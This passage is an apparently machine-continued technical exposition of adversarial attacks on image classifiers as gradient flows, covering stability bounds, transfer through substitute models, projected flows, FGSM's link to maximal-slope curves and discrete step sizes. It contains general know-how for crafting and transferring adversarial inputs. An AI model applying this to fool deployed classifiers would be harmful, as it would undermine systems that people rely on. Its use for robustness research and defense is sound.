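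Subtracting the rest-point equation for y\* from x\* = x₀ + ∇ℓ(x\*)/λ gives ‖x\* − y\*‖ ≤ D₀ + (β/λ)‖x\* − y\*‖, which rearranges to the same limit. The changes x\* − x₀ and y\* − y₀ differ by at most βD₀/(λ − β), or about 0.11D₀ for β = 5 and λ = 50. When the penalty λ is large, an attacker can therefore compute a change for one photograph and reuse it on a very similar one with little loss. If λ is only slightly above β, the two changes may be very different.

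For λ < β, the bound grows exponentially, and the two attacks can end up at unrelated places.

### Two models, and attacks on a substitute

An attacker who can't see the target model's weights can compute an attack on a substitute model and submit the result to the target. The attack transfers if it fools the target too.

Let ℓ_A and ℓ_B be the losses of the two models, and suppose that their input gradients differ by at most η at every input. Both trajectories start at x₀ and have the same penalty. We can split the difference between the gradients into two parts:

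∇ℓ_A(x) − ∇ℓ_B(y) = [∇ℓ_A(x) − ∇ℓ_A(y)] + [∇ℓ_A(y) − ∇ℓ_B(y)]

The first bracket is at most βD and the second at most η. Hence D′ ≤ (β − λ)D + η, and since D(0) = 0,

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ η(e^((β−λ)t) − 1)/(β − λ)

Only one of the two models needs to be smooth, and it can be either. With η = 0.1, β = 5 and t = 1, the gap is at most 2.9 without a penalty and 0.063 with λ = 6. For λ > β, the gap never exceeds η/(λ − β). Control engineers use the same limit for a system with an unknown disturbance. In *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control* (2020), the disturbed trajectory stays in a tube around the undisturbed one, whose radius is proportional to the size of the disturbance divided by the contraction rate.

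The two models can also be the same network at two moments in training. Sinha and colleagues prove that the attack's two end points are then separated by at most a constant times the change in the weights, divided by λ − β. They use this bound to show that the attack moves training inputs about as far, on average, as it moves inputs from the whole population.

A hard budget can break this stability. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, study how the worst-case input depends on the weights. For a linear classifier with an ℓ2 budget, the worst-case input moves smoothly around a sphere as the weights change, as long as the weights stay away from zero. With an ℓ∞ budget, it is at a corner of a box, and even a tiny change that flips the sign of one weight makes it jump to another corner, 2ε away.

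Kanai and colleagues also find that flattening the loss around the input can make the attack more sensitive to the weights. When the worst-case input lies inside the budget, only the loss's downward curvature limits how far that input moves as the weights change, so flattening the loss can let it move further. A distance penalty adds its own curvature, and a flatter loss then makes the worst-case input more stable.

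If η is small and the penalty is heavy, the bound guarantees that an attacker using a substitute submits an input close to the one they would have computed on the target itself. The target's loss at the two inputs then differs by at most G times the distance between them. However, independently trained networks rarely have a small η, and ordinary networks are far from smooth.

Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, measured how quickly the input gradient turns. They added random noise of up to 1/255 per pixel to photographs and computed the cosine between the gradients with and without the noise, which is 1 if the direction has not changed. The cosine averaged 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier and 0.98 for two versions of the same network trained on adversarial examples.

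These figures give a rough estimate of the factor e^(βt) in the bound. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 0.88. A cosine of 0.64 means that the gradient changes by at least 0.77 of its own length over that distance, so β is at least 0.87 times the length of the gradient. (ResNet-50 uses ReLUs and has no finite β, so this is an effective value at the scale of the noise.) Changing every pixel by 8/255 moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 12.2. If the input travels that far without a penalty, at a speed equal to the length of its initial gradient, the factor is at least 40,000, so the bound gives essentially no assurance about attacks computed on an ordinary substitute. For the adversarially trained networks, the same calculation gives a factor of about 16.

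Such attacks often work anyway, and they work better when the substitute is smoother. Jiang and Chen attacked 1,000 photographs using iterative FGSM with momentum and a budget of 16/255, then tested the results on four other networks. Attacks computed on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the targets 44.0% of the time on average, while those computed on an adversarially trained one fooled them 76.0% of the time.

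They also tried randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation, which averages out some of the noise in the gradient. This raised the ordinary network's rate to 58.6% but lowered the adversarially trained network's to 65.7%. This fits the idea that a rapidly turning gradient hampers transfer, since only the ordinary network had much noise to remove. Jiang and Chen consider this mechanism possible but not established.

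The separation bound depends on η as well as on smoothness. In another of their experiments, the substitutes were ResNet-50s adversarially trained with budgets from 0 to 8/255, and the target was an ordinary network of a different design. The attack success rate rose from 41.2% without adversarial training to 88.4% at a training budget of 0.5/255, then fell to 44.4% at 8/255. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) attributes this kind of peak to a trade-off between the substitute's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's, and finds that both correlate strongly with transfer. In the bound, stronger adversarial training would lower β but raise η. The comparison is only qualitative, because the bound does not apply to these attacks, which used sign steps and a hard budget.

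An attack can succeed even when η is large. If the target's gradient is always twice as long as the substitute's and points the same way, η may be large, but without a penalty both inputs follow the same curve at different speeds. Perpendicular gradients alone don't prevent transfer either. *TRS* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on the probability of transfer, which depend on β and on the cosine between the two models' gradients. Transfer between two smooth models with perpendicular gradients is guaranteed to be low, but the decision boundaries of two rough models can lie arbitrarily close together even if their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

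The paper tests this by training groups of networks that vote on the label. Under a 50-step attack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients had 0.0% accuracy, and one also trained for smoothness had 50.5%. The attacker had full access to the group, so these accuracies measure robustness in general and not only transfer.

### The trajectory and the clean input

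The last comparison is between a trajectory and the clean input it started from, which stays where it is. Let g₀ = ‖∇ℓ(x₀)‖ be the length of the gradient at the start. After the input has moved a distance D, the gradient is at most g₀ + βD long, while the penalty pulls back with strength λD. Therefore D′ ≤ (β − λ)D + g₀, and

‖x(t) − x₀‖ ≤ g₀(e^((β−λ)t) − 1)/(β − λ)

With β = 5 and t = 1, the input can move up to 29.5g₀ without a penalty, but only up to 0.63g₀ with a penalty of λ = 6. For λ > β, the displacement never exceeds g₀/(λ − β).

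This displacement bound limits the same distance as the radius bound G/λ, but it starts from the actual gradient at x₀ and uses β to limit how fast that gradient can grow. In the logistic example with a starting score of 1, G = 5 and β = 6.25, but g₀ is only about 1.34.

| λ | Actual final distance | g₀/(λ − β) | G/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.326 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| 12.5 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.400 |
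| 20 | 0.092 | 0.098 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.200 |

The decision boundary is 0.2 away, so the displacement bound rules out a flip when 1.34/(λ − 6.25) is below 0.2, which requires λ above about 13. The true threshold is 12.5, and the radius bound gives 25. The displacement bound comes close to the true threshold because the curvature of the loss between the starting point and the boundary is between 4.9 and 6.25, close to its maximum throughout.

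The bound is loose for the more confident starting point, which has a score of 4 and λ = 3. Because λ is below β, the bound grows without limit, and after t = 1.05 it no longer rules out a flip. The input actually stops after moving 0.036, and the boundary is 0.8 away.

A local value of β solves this problem. Davydov and Bullo note that contraction results still hold inside a convex region that trajectories can't leave, even if the system does not contract elsewhere. Within 0.04 of the confident starting point, the curvature is at most 0.54. Using 0.54 as β bounds the displacement by 0.0365, which is less than 0.04, so the input never reaches the edge of the region where the local value is valid. For a neural network, it is hard to prove a curvature bound throughout such a region, because sampling a few points is not enough.

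### When the bounds are exact, loose or false

All four bounds are exact for the quadratic loss ℓ(x) = (β/2)‖x − c‖², where c is a fixed point. Its gradient is β(x − c), so the difference between two trajectories with the same penalty centre obeys z′ = (β − λ)z and grows by exactly e^((β−λ)t). For the comparison of two models, we can add a linear term to one model's loss, which shifts its gradient by a constant vector of length η. So no better bound is possible without more information about the loss.

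The logistic loss curves only along w, and its gradient levels off at length 5, whereas a quadratic loss curves upwards equally in every direction and its gradient grows forever. Suppose two inputs both start with a score very close to 1 and move without a penalty. If they differ only at right angles to w, the gap between them never changes. If they differ along w, solving the equation shows that the gap grows by a factor approaching 1 + e, or about 3.7. The bound on this factor is 518 at t = 1 and keeps growing.

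When the gradient's norm is at most G, a cruder bound eventually becomes tighter than the exponential one. Without a penalty, two inputs separate at a rate of at most 2G, so their distance grows at most linearly. If they share a penalty centre, they end up at most 2G/λ apart. The exponential bounds are therefore most useful over short times or with a heavy penalty.

The bounds can hold when the loss is not smooth, but they can fail if its gradient jumps. With ELUs, the gradient is continuous and only its slope jumps. The bounds still hold in this case because, for a locally Lipschitz field, the contraction condition only has to hold almost everywhere, as *On Weakly Contracting Dynamics for Convex Optimization* (2024) explains. With ReLUs, the gradient itself can jump. For the loss max(0, x) without a penalty, an input that starts at −δ never moves, while one that starts at δ moves right at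 speed 1. After time t they are 2δ + t apart, however small δ is, so no finite growth factor can hold.

A gradient jump in the other direction does not push trajectories apart. For the loss −|x|, inputs on both sides of 0 move towards it and stay there, and the one-sided Lipschitz constant is 0 even though the ordinary constant is infinite. ReLU networks can have both kinds of corner, and a single corner that pushes trajectories apart is enough to invalidate the bounds if it lies along a trajectory.

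Taking the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, creates jumps in the velocity even when the network is perfectly smooth, so making the network smoother doesn't help. The loss x²/2 has β = 1, but if the velocity is sign(x), inputs at −δ and δ immediately move apart at speed 2.

### Close trajectories can both be harmful

A small gap between two trajectories does not determine whether either one reaches a wrong label. In the logistic example with a starting score of 1 and λ = 10, the system contracts at a rate of at least 3.75, so every trajectory converges to the same point, which the classifier mislabels. This contraction makes the attack more dependable, because the attack succeeds from any starting point.

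To show that a trajectory is harmless, we need to know how far it moves from the clean input and how far away the decision boundary is. The displacement bound limits the first distance, but only for the path that the penalised equation produces. At λ = 20, the trajectory in the logistic example stops 0.092 from the clean input and the label doesn't change, but an adversarial example still exists just over 0.2 away, and another attack could find it.

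*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) gives lower bounds on the size of any change that causes misclassification. If misclassification requires a loss of at least ℓ₀, the change must be at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x₀)) divided by the Lipschitz constant of the loss. A tighter version combines the gradient at the clean input with a bound on the error of the linear approximation, much as the displacement bound combines g₀ with β. Even when the gradient is small, an adversarial image can lie close to the clean one if the linear approximation is poor.

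## Trajectories under a fixed budget and the fast gradient sign method

Most attacks used to test networks have a hard budget instead of a distance penalty. A penalty of λ = G/ε also keeps the input within ε of x₀, but the input tends to stop too early. In the logistic example with a starting score of 1, the decision boundary is 0.2 away, so a budget of ε = 0.25 is enough to cross it. The matching penalty, λ = 20, stops the input only 0.09 from x₀. An attacker who wants to use the whole budget can drop the penalty and change the equation only where the input reaches the limit.

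### Projecting the gradient at the boundary

Rajdeep Haldar and Qifan Song do this in *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*. Their equation is

x′(t) = P(x(t))∇ℓ(x(t)), with x(0) = x₀

Inside the budget, P(x) leaves the gradient unchanged, so the input follows ordinary gradient flow. On the boundary, P(x) removes the part of the gradient that would move the input outside the budget.

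With an ℓ2 budget, the boundary is a sphere around x₀. Let n = (x − x₀)/ε be the unit vector that points straight out of it. Then

P(x)∇ℓ(x) = ∇ℓ(x) − (n·∇ℓ(x))n

and the input slides along the sphere. For example, let x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and suppose that the input has reached (0.6, 0.8), where the gradient is (2, 1). The outward part of the gradient is 2n = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it leaves a velocity of (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to n.

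With an ℓ∞ budget, the boundary is the surface of a box. P(x) sets the velocity to zero in every coordinate that has reached its limit and leaves the other coordinates' velocities unchanged. For example, an input at (1, 0.3) in a box of radius 1, with the same gradient (2, 1), has velocity (0, 1).

In the logistic example with ε = 0.25, the ℓ2 path runs straight to the edge of the budget and stops with a score of −0.25, so the label flips. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the second coordinate reaches its limit first because its weight is larger. The first coordinate continues until it also reaches its limit, and the input ends in a corner of the box with a score of −0.75. FGSM reaches the same corner in one step.

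Since P is an orthogonal projection, the loss never falls along the path:

dℓ/dt = ∇ℓ·P∇ℓ = ‖P∇ℓ‖² ≥ 0

The input stops moving where the gradient is zero, or at a boundary point where the projected gradient is zero. On a sphere, the second case occurs when the gradient is parallel to the normal n. In a box, every coordinate must either be at its limit or have a zero gradient.

### Sorting inputs by where they end up

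Haldar and Song ask whether a neural network could learn the attack as a function that takes an input and returns the change to it. They begin with the flow without a budget. Under their assumptions, every path leads to a critical point, where the input gradient is zero. The inputs whose paths lead to the same critical point form its stable set, and the stable sets partition the input space.

Suppose the input is a single number and the loss has peaks at −1 and 1 with a low point at 0. The attack moves inputs below 0 to −1 and inputs above 0 to 1, and leaves 0 where it is. The destination is constant on each side and jumps at 0. Haldar and Song argue that, in general, the attack varies smoothly within each stable set if the gradient does, and that any jumps are at the borders.

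They then prove that a ReLU network can approximate a piecewise smooth function of this kind to any accuracy, except on a small set of inputs around the jumps. The number of weights the network needs grows like (1/error)^(d/ω), where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data and ω measures the smoothness of the function. With d = 10 and ω = 2, halving the error takes 32 times as many weights.

In one experiment, an attack network and a classifier were trained against each other on four two-dimensional datasets, with a budget of 0.2. Once trained, the attack network needs only a forward pass to attack each new input, with no gradients from the classifier. Its ℓ2 attacks pointed almost exactly along the classifier's input gradient, while its ℓ∞ attacks pointed only along the diagonals. On the circles dataset, training against ℓ∞ attacks turned the classifier's round decision boundary into a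 square.

The learned attack caused fewer errors than projected gradient descent on two of the datasets and about as many on a third. The comparison somewhat favours projected gradient descent, which stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier. Results on two-dimensional data are also weak evidence about photographs, where the dimension d is much larger.

### Whether the path ends at the best attack

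Haldar and Song's Theorem 2.1 makes a much stronger claim, that the flow ends at the best attack within the budget. It assumes that

- the loss is twice continuously differentiable almost everywhere,
- it has finitely many critical points, at least ε apart, and
- none of them is degenerate, meaning that the matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue there.

The theorem concerns a modified flow that adds a small push near each saddle point, where plain gradient flow can come to rest. A saddle point is a critical point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

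The proof shows that the end point satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions and a second-order condition. Together these conditions imply that the point is a local maximum, with the highest loss among nearby points, but they don't rule out a higher loss elsewhere within the budget.

A one-dimensional loss shows the difference. Let ℓ(x) = x²/2 + x³/6, with x₀ = −0.1 and ε = 1. The critical points, 0 and −2, are nondegenerate and far enough apart, so the theorem's assumptions hold. The gradient at −0.1 is negative, so the input moves left and stops at −1.1, where the loss is 0.38. Moving right would have taken it to 0.9, where the loss is 0.53, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this loss.

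Even the weaker claim, that the path ends at a local maximum, needs a repair. As written, P removes the whole component of the gradient along n, even when that component points back inside. In a box, a coordinate that has reached its limit can therefore never leave it. Take the concave loss

ℓ(x) = −50(2z₁ + z₂)² − ½(z₁ − 2z₂)², with z = x − (0.9, 0.9)

and a box of radius 1 around the origin. The only maximum is at (0.9, 0.9), inside the box. Starting from the origin, the path first swings wide and hits the wall x₁ = 1 at about x₂ = 0.51. The first coordinate then stays at 1 for good, and the input ends at (1, 0.71), where the gradient points back into the box. The remedy is to stop a coordinate only while its gradient points outwards. Clipping in iterative FGSM already works this way, because the next step can bring a clipped coordinate back.

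The push near saddle points also has a problem, because it can move the resting point slightly without removing it. The push acts along the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, and it fades to zero at a small distance from the saddle. For example, ℓ = (s² − r²)/2 has a saddle at s = r = 0, and a push of strength ψ gives s′ = s + ψ. This velocity is positive at s = 0 and negative at the point on the negative side where the push has faded to zero, so it must be zero somewhere between them.

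Let ℓ(x) = x₁ + x₂², with x₀ = (0, 0) and an ℓ2 budget of 1. The input moves right along the axis and stops at (1, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is parallel to n, so it has no component along the circle. This point is not a local maximum on the circle, because the loss rises in both directions and reaches 1.25 at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Inputs that start slightly above or below the axis end near the upper or lower maximum, respectively. The budget causes this jump in the endpoint, since the gradient of the loss is never zero. A partition based on the flow without a budget can therefore miss some of the places where the attack changes abruptly.

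Only exceptional starting points lead to a saddle, and a little noise is enough to avoid them. Haldar and Song recommend noise in practice, since computing the push would require finding every saddle point of the network. They add that random batches already supply some noise in projected gradient descent. This seems doubtful, because the input gradient of one photograph normally doesn't depend on the others in the batch, and random starting points are a more likely source of the noise.

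With the repaired projection, the flow typically climbs to a local maximum of the loss. If the loss is concave throughout the budget, this maximum is also the best attack, but a neural network's loss is usually not concave.

Haldar and Song also present iterative FGSM as a discrete version of their flow that converges to the flow as the steps shrink. However, their equation contains no sign function, so iterative FGSM needs its own equation. If the gradient is (3, 1), the projected flow moves in the direction (3, 1), while iterative FGSM moves in the direction (1, 1), however small the steps are.

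### Raising the loss as fast as a speed limit allows

Weigand and colleagues derive that equation by limiting the input's speed. (The journal version of their paper appeared in 2026.) Among all curves with a speed of at most 1, they look for those that raise the loss as fast as possible. Two conditions must hold at almost every time t:

‖x′(t)‖ ≤ 1 and dℓ/dt ≥ ‖∇ℓ(x(t))‖\*

They write this for an energy E = −ℓ, which falls as the loss rises. By the chain rule, dℓ/dt = ∇ℓ·x′. When the speed is at most 1, this is at most ‖∇ℓ‖\* by the definition of the dual norm, so the loss can't rise faster than the second condition requires.

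They call such a curve an ∞-curve of maximal slope. It is the limit, as p goes to infinity, of a family of flows in which the input moves at speed ‖∇ℓ‖\*^(1/(p−1)). For p = 2 this is ordinary gradient flow, and the speed equals the size of the gradient. A gradient of size 0.01 gives a speed of 0.01 for p = 2, 0.63 for p = 11 and 0.95 for p = 101. As p grows, the speed approaches 1 wherever the gradient is not zero.

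For the loss −x²/2, which peaks at 0, gradient flow from x = 1 follows e^(−t) and approaches the peak without reaching it. The ∞-curve from the same point follows 1 − t, reaches the peak at t = 1, and stops abruptly.

Weigand and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent to a differential inclusion:

x′(t) ∈ the set of all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1 that maximise ∇ℓ(x(t))·v

The best v attains the maximum in the definition of the dual norm. For the ℓ∞ norm it is the sign of the gradient, and for ℓ2 it points along the gradient. For ℓ1 it moves only the coordinate where the gradient is largest in absolute value, so a gradient of (3, −4) gives v = (0, −1).

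The sign function jumps at zero, so when a coordinate of the gradient is zero, the inclusion's ℓ∞ rule allows the corresponding input coordinate any velocity between −1 and 1. At the peak of −x²/2, for instance, the input can have velocity 0 and stay there. Signed steps of a fixed size would usually overshoot the peak and then move back and forth across it.

The inclusion does not restore the Grönwall bounds, because two curves can separate even if they start from the same input.

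Weigand and colleagues include a budget by adding a term to the energy that is zero inside the budget and infinite outside. The smallest available slope then replaces the gradient. In a box, a coordinate at its limit is treated as having zero gradient while its real gradient points outwards. It stays at the limit but can leave as soon as the gradient turns inwards, which avoids the fault in Haldar and Song's projection. For a continuously differentiable loss, at least one such curve starts from every input.

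### From the curve to FGSM

To construct these curves, Weigand and colleagues use a minimizing movement scheme. They divide a total time T into n steps of length τ = T/n, and at each step move to the best point within reach:

xₖ₊₁ = a point with the lowest energy E (the highest loss) among all x with ‖x − xₖ‖ ≤ τ

No step is longer than τ, so the speed never exceeds 1. This keeps all the approximate paths in a bounded region and prevents them from oscillating wildly. A version of the Arzelà–Ascoli compactness theorem then guarantees that some sequence of ever finer paths converges to a curve, and they show that this curve satisfies both conditions.

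The scheme is expensive, because every step is a small attack problem in its own right. The cheaper version replaces the loss by its linear approximation at the current point:

xₖ₊₁ = a point that maximises ℓ(xₖ) + ∇ℓ(xₖ)·(x − xₖ) among all x with ‖x − xₖ‖ ≤ τ

In the ℓ∞ norm, and without a budget for now, this has an explicit solution:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + τ·sign(∇ℓ(xₖ))

This is the signed gradient step, which is also an explicit Euler step for the differential inclusion, with one of the allowed velocities. FGSM takes a single step with τ = ε, so it approximates the whole curve up to time ε by one straight line in the direction that was best at the start.

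The same calculation covers other norms. With the ℓ2 norm, it gives a step of length τ along the gradient. The length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so the attack doesn't slow down where the loss is nearly flat.

Replacing the loss by its linear approximation causes an error of at most ½βτ². Weigand and colleagues make this replacement twice in each of the T/τ steps, so the errors add up to at most βTτ. With β = 5, T = 1 and τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.05. The total error goes to zero as τ does, so the linearized scheme converges in the same sense as the one that uses the exact loss. The bound covers the error in the loss that the proof has to account for, but not the distance between the discrete path and the curve.

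### Convergence as the steps shrink

Weigand and colleagues prove two convergence results. Both assume the loss is continuously differentiable and has a finite β, which rules out most ReLU networks. Networks can satisfy this assumption by using the GELU activation, a smooth approximation of ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

One result covers times up to T = ε in any ℓp norm, as long as the budget uses the same norm. In n steps of length ε/n, the input moves a total distance of at most ε, so it stays within the budget and the projection has no effect.

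Attackers usually run iterative FGSM for longer, as Kurakin and colleagues did. The other result allows any total time T, but only for the standard ℓ∞ version with clipping. It relies on a lemma that a signed step followed by clipping gives the same loss, in the linear approximation, as the best point within τ of the current input and within ε of the clean one. Both limits are boxes with sides along the axes, so each coordinate can be chosen separately. Moving a coordinate as far as τ allows and then clipping it to the ε limit gives its best value.

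The lemma fails with an ℓ2 budget. Let x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1, and suppose the input is at (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1) and τ = 0.5. A step of length τ along the gradient leads to (1.35, 0.35), and projecting back onto the circle gives (0.97, 0.25), where x₁ + x₂ is 1.22. The best point that satisfies both limits is (0.88, 0.48), where x₁ + x₂ is 1.36.

Making the steps smaller does not close this gap. The projection removes the outward part of each step, so the input moves along the circle at a speed of about 0.71, while the ∞-curve would move at the full speed of 1. Both velocities point in the same direction, so the projected method follows the same route more slowly. The lack of a theorem for ℓ2 budgets therefore matters more for the attack's timing than for its endpoint.

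### Several curves from the same input

Both results establish convergence only along a subsequence. If we run iterative FGSM with 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, always for the same total time, infinitely many of these runs approach some ∞-curve, but the rest may not approach the same one.

If only one ∞-curve starts from the input, the whole sequence converges to it, because every subsequence has a further subsequence that converges to that curve. In the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms, however, the curve may not be unique.

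Weigand and colleagues give a two-dimensional example that, written for a loss instead of an energy, is ℓ(x) = x₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the first coordinate must move at speed 1, but the second may have any velocity between −1 and 1. For example, (t, 0) and (t, t) are both ∞-curves starting from the origin.

Here the choice makes no difference to the attacker, since both curves have loss t at time t. A more complicated loss might start to depend on x₂ further along, and the two curves would then have different losses. Programs usually set sign(0) = 0, which selects (t, 0). But a tiny positive gradient in the second coordinate, even one due to rounding, would make a program follow (t, t) instead.

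The ℓ2 norm does not have this problem while the gradient is nonzero, because only one unit vector points along it.

### The two-moons experiment

To illustrate the theory, Weigand and colleagues trained two small networks, one using ReLU and the other GELU, on 1,000 points from the two-moons dataset, a pair of interlocking half-circles in the plane. They ran iterative FGSM and the minimizing movement scheme from the same points and compared the paths.

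The paths for the ReLU network start at (0.1, 0.55), where the output was about 0.97 and the correct value was 1. The budget was 0.2, and τ ranged from 0.2, which is a single FGSM step, down to 0.001. The minimizing movement scheme needs the best point in a small box at every step. To avoid getting stuck in local optima, 30 particles searched each box and shared information about where the energy was low.

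They also measured the gap between the two methods from 50 starting points, taking the largest ℓ∞ distance between the two paths at matching steps for each point and averaging over the 50. The average gap shrank towards zero as τ decreased, and shrank faster for the GELU network. The theory predicts no rate for either network and does not cover the ReLU network.

This check compares iterative FGSM with a particle search, which is also approximate. Nobody has a formula for the true curve, and the two methods could agree with each other while both are some distance from it. The result is consistent with the theorems, but it doesn't measure how accurate iterative FGSM is.

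Weigand and colleagues suspect that the minimizing movement scheme, not iterative FGSM, causes the slower convergence with ReLUs. They illustrate this with the loss x₂ + max(x₁, 0.1), starting from the origin. The gradient there is (0, 1), so iterative FGSM moves straight up. If τ is greater than 0.1, the minimizing movement scheme can step beyond the crease at x₁ = 0.1, so it moves diagonally toward the corner (τ, τ), where the loss is higher.

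To the left of the crease, the first coordinate of the gradient is zero, so the inclusion allows x₁ to move at any speed up to 1. The diagonal path is therefore an ∞-curve, as is the path straight up, which the paper regards as the true flow. The same thing happens in the paper's own example of non-uniqueness. The two methods may differ here because they follow different solutions, not because one is inaccurate.

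### From one input to a whole data distribution

So far, the attacker has moved one input at a time. Adversarial training uses the average of the worst-case loss over all the training data, and Weigand and colleagues show that this average is also the answer to a single problem about distributions:

average over the data of [max of ℓ(x) over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε] = max of the average loss over all distributions within distance ε of the data

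We measure how far apart two distributions are with the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For each way of moving one distribution onto the other, we find the longest distance that any point travels, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these. Points with different labels are infinitely far apart, so the attacker can move the photographs but not relabel them.

To prove the equality, we first move every input to its worst point. No input moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution is one of those on the right, and the right side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, any distribution on the right comes from moving each input by at most ε. No such move can raise the loss above its value at that input's worst point, so the right side is also no larger than the left. We must still show that we can choose the worst points measurably, so that the averages are well defined.

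The ∞-Wasserstein limit applies to each input separately, which exactly matches the usual perturbation budget. Sinha and colleagues instead limited the average transport cost across inputs.

The ∞-curves extend to distributions in the same way. Weigand and colleagues prove that a moving distribution raises the average loss as fast as possible, up to time ε, exactly when almost every input in it follows the differential inclusion. Attacking a whole dataset this way is therefore the same as attacking each input separately. They suspect, but do not prove, that a similar result holds for longer times, when the budget starts to constrain the movement.

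Increasing the loss as fast as possible at each moment does not always give the highest final loss. With the loss x²/2 + x³/6, the ∞-curve from −0.1 also moves left and reaches −1.1 at time 1, although the loss is higher at 0.9. Like a single trajectory, the flow of distributions can therefore end below the maximum in the equality above.

A distribution can also describe an attacker who chooses at random. In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the defender pick a classifier at random from a weighted mixture and the attacker pick a point at random from the budget ball around each input. They randomise both sides because the game between a single classifier and a deterministic attacker may have no equilibrium, while the randomised game has one under mild assumptions.

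The defender is a mixture of classifiers, each treated as a particle in a flow. Each classifier's weights move down the gradient of its loss under attack, and classifiers with a lower loss gain a larger share of the mixture. The attacker responds to the average of the defender's past mixtures. To keep the attack spread out, Xie and colleagues add an entropy term, which makes the probability of each point proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a constant. The attacker therefore favours points with a high loss anywhere in the ball, not only those uphill from x₀.

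In practice, they sample from this distribution with projected gradient steps plus random noise, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary iterative attack. The sampler may take a long time to find a distant peak. They prove that the continuous-time flow approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, where T is the elapsed time. The proof does not directly cover the algorithm, which has only a few classifiers in its mixture, takes discrete steps and samples approximately.

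## Computing the trajectory in discrete steps

Real attacks often take only a few large steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues attacked an undefended ResNet-50 with signed steps of a quarter of the budget, and the median image needed only three. Three straight steps can end far from a smooth trajectory, so results about the trajectory may not apply to the attack.

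### The error of Euler's method

Suppose the vector field v has Lipschitz constant M, and the acceleration ‖x″(t)‖ along the exact path never exceeds A. Let eₖ be the distance between the Euler point xₖ and the exact path at time kτ. During one step, the exact path bends away from a straight line by at most ½Aτ². The error from earlier steps can also grow, because the velocity at the Euler point differs from the velocity on the path by at most Meₖ. Together,

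eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + Mτ)eₖ + ½Aτ²

Both paths start at x₀, so e₀ = 0. Summing the geometric series and using 1 + Mτ ≤ e^(Mτ) bounds the error at every step up to time T:

error ≤ (τA/2M)(e^(MT) − 1)

Halving the step size halves the bound and doubles the number of gradients to compute. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) gives a slightly looser form of the same result in its appendix.

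For the penalised equation, M is at most β + λ. If λ is greater than β, the input never moves faster than its starting speed g₀, so A is at most (β + λ)g₀. With β = 5, λ = 6, T = 1 and τ = 0.01, the error bound is about 299g₀. This is too large to be useful, because the displacement bound limits the input's total movement to 0.63g₀.

The problem is again that the ordinary Lipschitz constant does not account for the pull of the penalty. When τ is at most 1/λ, each Euler step shrinks the old error, multiplying it by at most 1 − τ(λ − β). The accumulated error is then at most τA/(2(λ − β)), however long the attack runs. In the same example, this bound is 0.055g₀.

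Neither bound covers iterative FGSM, because the sign function has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the convergence results of Weigand and colleagues give no rate.

### How large a step can be

Take two inputs with the same penalty centre and move each by one Euler step. If the loss is quadratic and the gap lies along one of its axes of curvature, the step multiplies the gap by a number between 1 − τ(λ + β) and 1 − τ(λ − β). For λ > β, both numbers lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when

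τ < 2/(β + λ)

Below this limit, the Euler steps converge to the penalised equation's only rest point for any loss with smoothness constant β, but above it they can fail to converge.

For example, let ℓ(x) = −(5/2)(x − 1.1)², with x₀ = 0 and λ = 6. Here β = 5, so the limit is 2/11, about 0.182. The velocity is 5.5 − 11x, and the exact path rises smoothly to 0.5.

| Step size τ | First four positions | What happens |
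|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.275, 0.399, 0.454, 0.479 | approaches 0.5 from below |
| 0.1 | 0.550, 0.495, 0.501, 0.500 | overshoots slightly, then settles |
| 0.17 | 0.935, 0.122, 0.829, 0.214 | swings widely, but settles eventually |
| 2/11 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | alternates forever |
| 0.2 | 1.1, −0.22, 1.364, −0.537 | swings grow without limit |

The divergence in the last row requires a loss that keeps getting steeper. If the input gradient is bounded, the input stays in a bounded region for any τ below 2/λ, although it may never converge.

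The limit can also be too strict. The logistic loss never curves downwards, so its limit is 2/λ.

At τ = 1/λ, the current change cancels and the Euler step becomes

xₖ₊₁ = x₀ + ∇ℓ(xₖ)/λ

This is the rest-point equation with the latest gradient inserted. It shrinks the distance to the rest point by a factor of at least β/λ at each step, which is the best rate any fixed step size can guarantee. An attacker who wants only the end point would therefore take fairly large steps rather than trace the path.

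The radius bound also holds for discrete steps. For τ ≤ 1/λ, each new perturbation is a weighted average of the old one and ∇ℓ(xₖ)/λ, so its length never exceeds G/λ.

Signed steps have no safe step size of this kind, because they don't shrink as the input approaches a peak. Doldo and colleagues found that projected gradient descent with fixed signed steps often cycles when it can't fool the model. Typically, the input jumps between two points on the surface of the box, one on each side of the best point. An attack without momentum or randomness must repeat itself once it returns to an earlier point, so Doldo and colleagues stop the attack there. This gives the same estimate of robustness as the full run, with up to 96% fewer iterations.

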